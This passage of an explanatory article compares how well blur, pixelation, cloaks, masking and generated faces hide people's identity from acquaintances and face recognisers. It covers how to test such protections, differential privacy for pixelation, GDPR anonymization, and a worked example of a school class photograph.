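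The table shows whether each observer can identify the person, a rough judgment based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Solid masking covers the face with one colour, cropping cuts the whole person out of the frame, and generated replacement swaps the face for an artificial one.

| | Stranger | Acquaintance | Off-the-shelf model | Adapted model | Future model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
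| Blur | rarely, if strong | often | sometimes | often | probably |
| Pixelation | rarely, if coarse | often | sometimes | often | probably, unless very coarse |
| Cloak | as easily as without it | yes | often not | yes | probably |
| Frequency removal | probably not, unless they stretch the contrast | untested | probably not | yes | yes |
| Solid masking | rarely | often, from hair, clothes or place | sometimes, from the surroundings | sometimes, from the surroundings | more often, from the surroundings |
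| Cropping | rarely | only through other clues | only through other clues | only through other clues | only through other clues |
| Generated replacement | rarely | often, from hair, clothes or place | depends on the generator | depends on the generator | depends on the generator |

### Why looking at the result is not a test

Demanet and colleagues pointed out that an editor who checks a protected picture by eye seldom knows the subject. The editor has also often just seen the original, which makes it hard to judge the protected version afresh.

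In *Protecting Multimedia Privacy from Both Humans and AI*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) blurred a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg to stop people from recognising him and added an adversarial perturbation to stop machines. FaceNet, a face recogniser, still matched the blurred photograph to Zuckerberg, with a score of 0.76 out of 1, but rejected the match after they added the perturbation. They judged that people would find the result hard to recognise, but didn't test this with viewers. They also didn't train a recogniser on pictures treated the same way, so the experiment covers only the off-the-shelf model.

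A formula can judge how much an image has changed more consistently than one person can. Raynal, Achanta and Humbert (2020), in *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, surveyed people about altered pictures and compared their answers with five such formulas. SSIM and HaarPSI agreed best with the answers, which made it possible to set a threshold beyond which people no longer understood the picture. An editor can't use this threshold to tell whether someone in the picture would still be recognisable to people who know him, such as his mother, because it only concerns recognising what a picture shows.

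People cannot reliably judge from a photograph's appearance whether it is protected against face recognition. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 protection methods on about 100,000 photographs of 2,069 people with three recent recognisers. Chameleon, a cloak, left visible noise on the faces but hid at most 27% of them. Adv-Makeup, which adds artificial make-up around the eyes, hid none. Only three methods hid a useful share, between 93% and 96%, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Two of the three were cloaks, like Chameleon. The recognisers had not trained on protected pictures, so a model that had would probably recognise more of the faces.

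### What a sound test contains

The tester should attack the protection as a well-informed opponent would. *SEBA* (2024), a framework for evaluating such protections, assumes that the attacker knows the method and its settings but not any secret key.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this knowledge helps. The team applied ten protection methods to photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Recognisers that had learned their features from clear photographs correctly identified fewer than 30% of the pictures for every method except Fawkes. The team then retrained one recogniser, ArcFace, on protected photographs of 9,000 other people. It correctly identified more than 60% of the pictures after blur and after Fawkes, and around 60% when a black strip covered the eyes. The team had deliberately chosen settings that looked safe at first, so these figures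 don't rank the methods, but they show that a test without retraining can make a method look much safer than it is.

Testing a protection against one attack is not enough, because the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the protection. Retraining made ArcFace worse at recognising faces that the CIAGAN method had replaced. With one noise-based method, training on a mixture of clear and protected pictures worked better than training on protected pictures alone. Attacks that restore the picture before recognition also need the right set-up. Todt and colleagues found that restored faces matched the right person 49.2% of the time on average when compared with clear photographs, and 27.1% when compared with protected ones.

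The tester also needs two baselines, the score from guessing and the score on the unprotected pictures. Together they give the share of the attacker's advantage that survives:

share left = (protected − guessing) / (unprotected − guessing).

McPherson and colleagues pixelated photos of 530 celebrities in 16-pixel blocks. Recognition accuracy was 57.6% on the pixelated photos and 75.5% on the originals, and random guessing would score 0.19%. Pixelation therefore left (57.6 − 0.19) / (75.5 − 0.19), or about 0.76, of the accuracy above chance. Chance has to be subtracted because 30% accuracy would be a serious failure of the protection among 1,000 people but is worse than guessing among three.

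Small groups are a harder test for the protection. Researchers usually test recognition among thousands of people, many of whom look alike, but a real attacker often has a short list of candidates. When Hanisch and colleagues reduced their set of 1,000 celebrities step by step to three, recognition rose by more than the better odds of guessing could explain. Even with their most protective method, which averaged each face with nine similar ones, the recogniser was right about 60% of the time among three random people and about 90% among three chosen because they were easy to tell apart.

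The tester then checks whether context can link the picture to a person or place. They give a vision-language model everything that will be public, including the caption, the date and other pictures from the same account, and ask who is pictured and where. Repeating this with the face completely covered shows how much the surroundings reveal on their own. VeilLens automates part of this check for locations.

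Finally, people who know the subject should look at the protected picture without having seen the original. It should be mixed with pictures of people they don't know, and they should write down a name instead of picking one from a list. The number of viewers limits what the tester can conclude. If none of 20 acquaintances recognises the person, the true recognition rate could still be as high as 14%, since a rate of 14% would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

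### A mathematical guarantee for pixelated images

Attacks can show that a protection fails, but not that it will withstand the next attack. Differential privacy, on which Ji and colleagues based their learnable budgets, gives a limit that holds for every attack, including future ones. It requires a method A to add random noise so that, for any two neighbouring images I₁ and I₂ and any possible output O,

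Pr[A(I₁) = O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(I₂) = O].

A small ε means the output hardly helps anyone tell the two images apart. With ε = 0.5, neither image is more than 1.65 times as likely as the other to produce any given output.

Fan, in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, calls two greyscale images neighbours if they have the same size and differ in at most m pixels. To find how much noise pixelation then needs, suppose that each block is b by b pixels. One pixel can change by at most 255, which changes the average of its block by at most 255/b². If m pixels change, the averages of all the blocks together change by at most

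D = 255m / b²,

whether the m pixels are all in one block or in several.

The noise comes from a Laplace distribution of scale s, in which the probability falls by a factor of e for every s grey levels away from zero. If a block's true average moves by d, the probability of any particular noisy value therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(d/s). Multiplying these factors over all the blocks gives at most e^(D/s). This meets the definition if D/s = ε, so

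s = D/ε = 255m / (b²ε).

Fan's paper uses this scale. With the paper's default settings of m = 16, b = 16 and ε = 0.5, it is 4,080/128, or about 32 grey levels. A block whose average is 120 might typically come out as 88 or 152.

The main gap in the guarantee is that it covers only sixteen pixels, which could be a 4 by 4 patch, and a face is much bigger. Fan's paper estimates that the eyes take up about 120 pixels in one face photograph and a pedestrian about 360 in a street scene. With the same noise, the ε for 360 pixels is 0.5 × 360/16, or 11.25, and e^11.25 is about 77,000. That would allow an attacker to be almost certain. Keeping ε at 0.5 for the 120 pixels around the eyes would require noise of scale 239, nearly the whole range from black to white.

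Experiments are therefore needed to show how much protection a whole face gets at the default settings. Fan trained a network on noisy, pixelated photographs of 40 people and tested it on 80 other photographs. It named 43.75% correctly at ε = 0.5, compared with 96.25% for plain pixelation and 2.5% for guessing. At ε = 0.1 it named 3.75% correctly, which is three photographs. In Reilly and Fan's *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, which used blocks of 4 pixels on the same collection, the rates were 68% at ε = 0.5 and 10% at ε = 0.1. ε alone is therefore a poor guide to how safe a face is.

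The guarantee also applies to one greyscale image at a time. A colour picture has three channels that must share the budget, which triples the noise in each. Ten pictures of the same person at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 5, because an attacker can average out the noise. Fan leaves linked pictures, such as video frames, to future work. The noise protects only the treated area. If the software pixelates only the woman's face, the "ckerei" on the shop sign stays as readable as before.

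*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025) varies the block size and the noise with each region's complexity to keep more useful detail. The user still has to decide how many pixels the private content covers.

### Removing or replacing the face

A solid mask needs no such calculation, because every face gives the same grey rectangle. Generated replacement can be equally safe, depending on what the generator receives. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (Hukkelås and Lindseth, 2023) used DeepPrivacy2, which blanks out the face and fills the hole with a network that works from the surroundings. The network never receives the face, so the result protects identity about as well as a mask. Other generators alter the original face, which often preserves the expression better but may also preserve part of the identity.

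Measured protection varies a lot. In *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), CIAGAN's replacement faces prevented recognition 46% to 77% of the time, depending on the recogniser, whereas in Wei and colleagues' test they prevented it for at least 93% of faces. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) found that recognisers could still re-identify many people after two other replacement methods, FAMS and LDFA.

Replacing a face also loses information about the person. Wei and colleagues ran the same software on each original face and its altered version and scored the agreement from 0 to 1. CIAGAN scored 0.75 for the direction of gaze, 0.53 for expression and 0.08 for the position of the facial features. It scored 0.25 for pulse, which software can measure in video from tiny changes in skin colour. DeID-rPPG, a method designed to preserve the pulse, scored 0.91 for pulse but did not hide anyone's identity. A clinic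 that wants to share videos for measuring heart rate would need a method that both preserves the pulse and hides the patient's identity.

People who share pictures care about different things. Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025), in *Imago Obscura*, asked seven experienced image editors to hide private details in photographs. The editors liked how natural generated replacements could look, but the generated people were sometimes bizarre, and the editors valued ordinary tools for their predictable results. Viewers can see that a grey rectangle hides something, but the team warns that generative tools make it easier to produce misleading pictures.

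For developers who train models on treated pictures, the loss in accuracy depends on the task. Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on such pictures and tested them on untreated ones. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for outlining people in street scenes and for locating joints and facial points in everyday photographs.

| Training pictures | Outlining people, faces treated | Outlining people, whole bodies treated | Locating joints, faces treated |
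|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 35.0 | 65.2 |
| Blur | 34.9 | 2.1 | 53.5 |
| Grey mask | 34.9 | 0.7 | 52.0 |
| Generated replacement | 35.0 | 20.3 | 60.6 |

Treating faces made almost no difference to how well the model outlined people, probably because faces in street scenes are small. Masking whole bodies ruined its performance, presumably because it had learned to detect grey silhouettes. Using generated bodies instead recovered more than half of the loss. Masking faces lowered the score for locating joints by 13 points, far more than the 2.5 points lost to black squares in Mahloujifar and colleagues' body-mapping test, so developers should measure the loss on their own task.

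### What the law asks

European data protection law no longer applies to a picture once it is anonymous. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person is identifiable if there are means that the publisher or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time, and current and developing technology. In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities assessed anonymization by asking whether someone could still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them.

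This standard doesn't require identification to be impossible, but it is stricter than checking whether an editor can recognise the person at a glance. Retraining a recogniser is cheap and the method is public, so a publisher can hardly claim that retraining is unlikely. Because the standard refers to developing technology, it also covers future models. A picture with a masked face can still count as personal data if the clothes and the street identify the person.

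### A class photograph

Suppose a primary school wants to put a class photograph of 24 children in uniform on its public website. One girl has moved to the town with her mother to get away from her father, who doesn't know where they live. The school has to hide that she is a pupil there. The observer who matters most is the father, who knows her well and can also run a face search. Anyone with the class list already knows she is a pupil.

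A cloak would not help here, because the father would still see her face. With blur or pixelation, he would still see her hair, her height and the way she stands, and he could identify the school from the uniform. A solid mask has the same weakness, and because hers would be the only covered face in the picture, it would also suggest that she is hiding from someone. If the caption names the children by row, it identifies her too.

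A generated face would attract less attention, but the hair and body would still be hers. Replacing her whole body would hide more, but the class photograph would then include a child who doesn't exist. The simplest solution is to take two photographs, one of the whole class to print for the families and one without her for the website. The school should ask her mother about the print too, since any family could post it online.

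The second photograph still needs a test. A drawing on the classroom wall may have the girl's name on it, and the sports day gallery may show her in the background. The school can use a vision-language model, preferably one running on the school's own computer, to list every name and every child in the pictures it plans to publish. A relative the mother trusts can then look through the same pictures, mixed with some from another school, and say whether the girl is in any of them. A model trained on the girl's photographs would be a further check, but it is hardly worth the risk of collecting them.

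If the school masks or crops an existing picture instead, it should export a new file, because some formats keep the original in a hidden layer or a thumbnail. It can take the page down at the end of the year, but that won't affect copies other people have already made.
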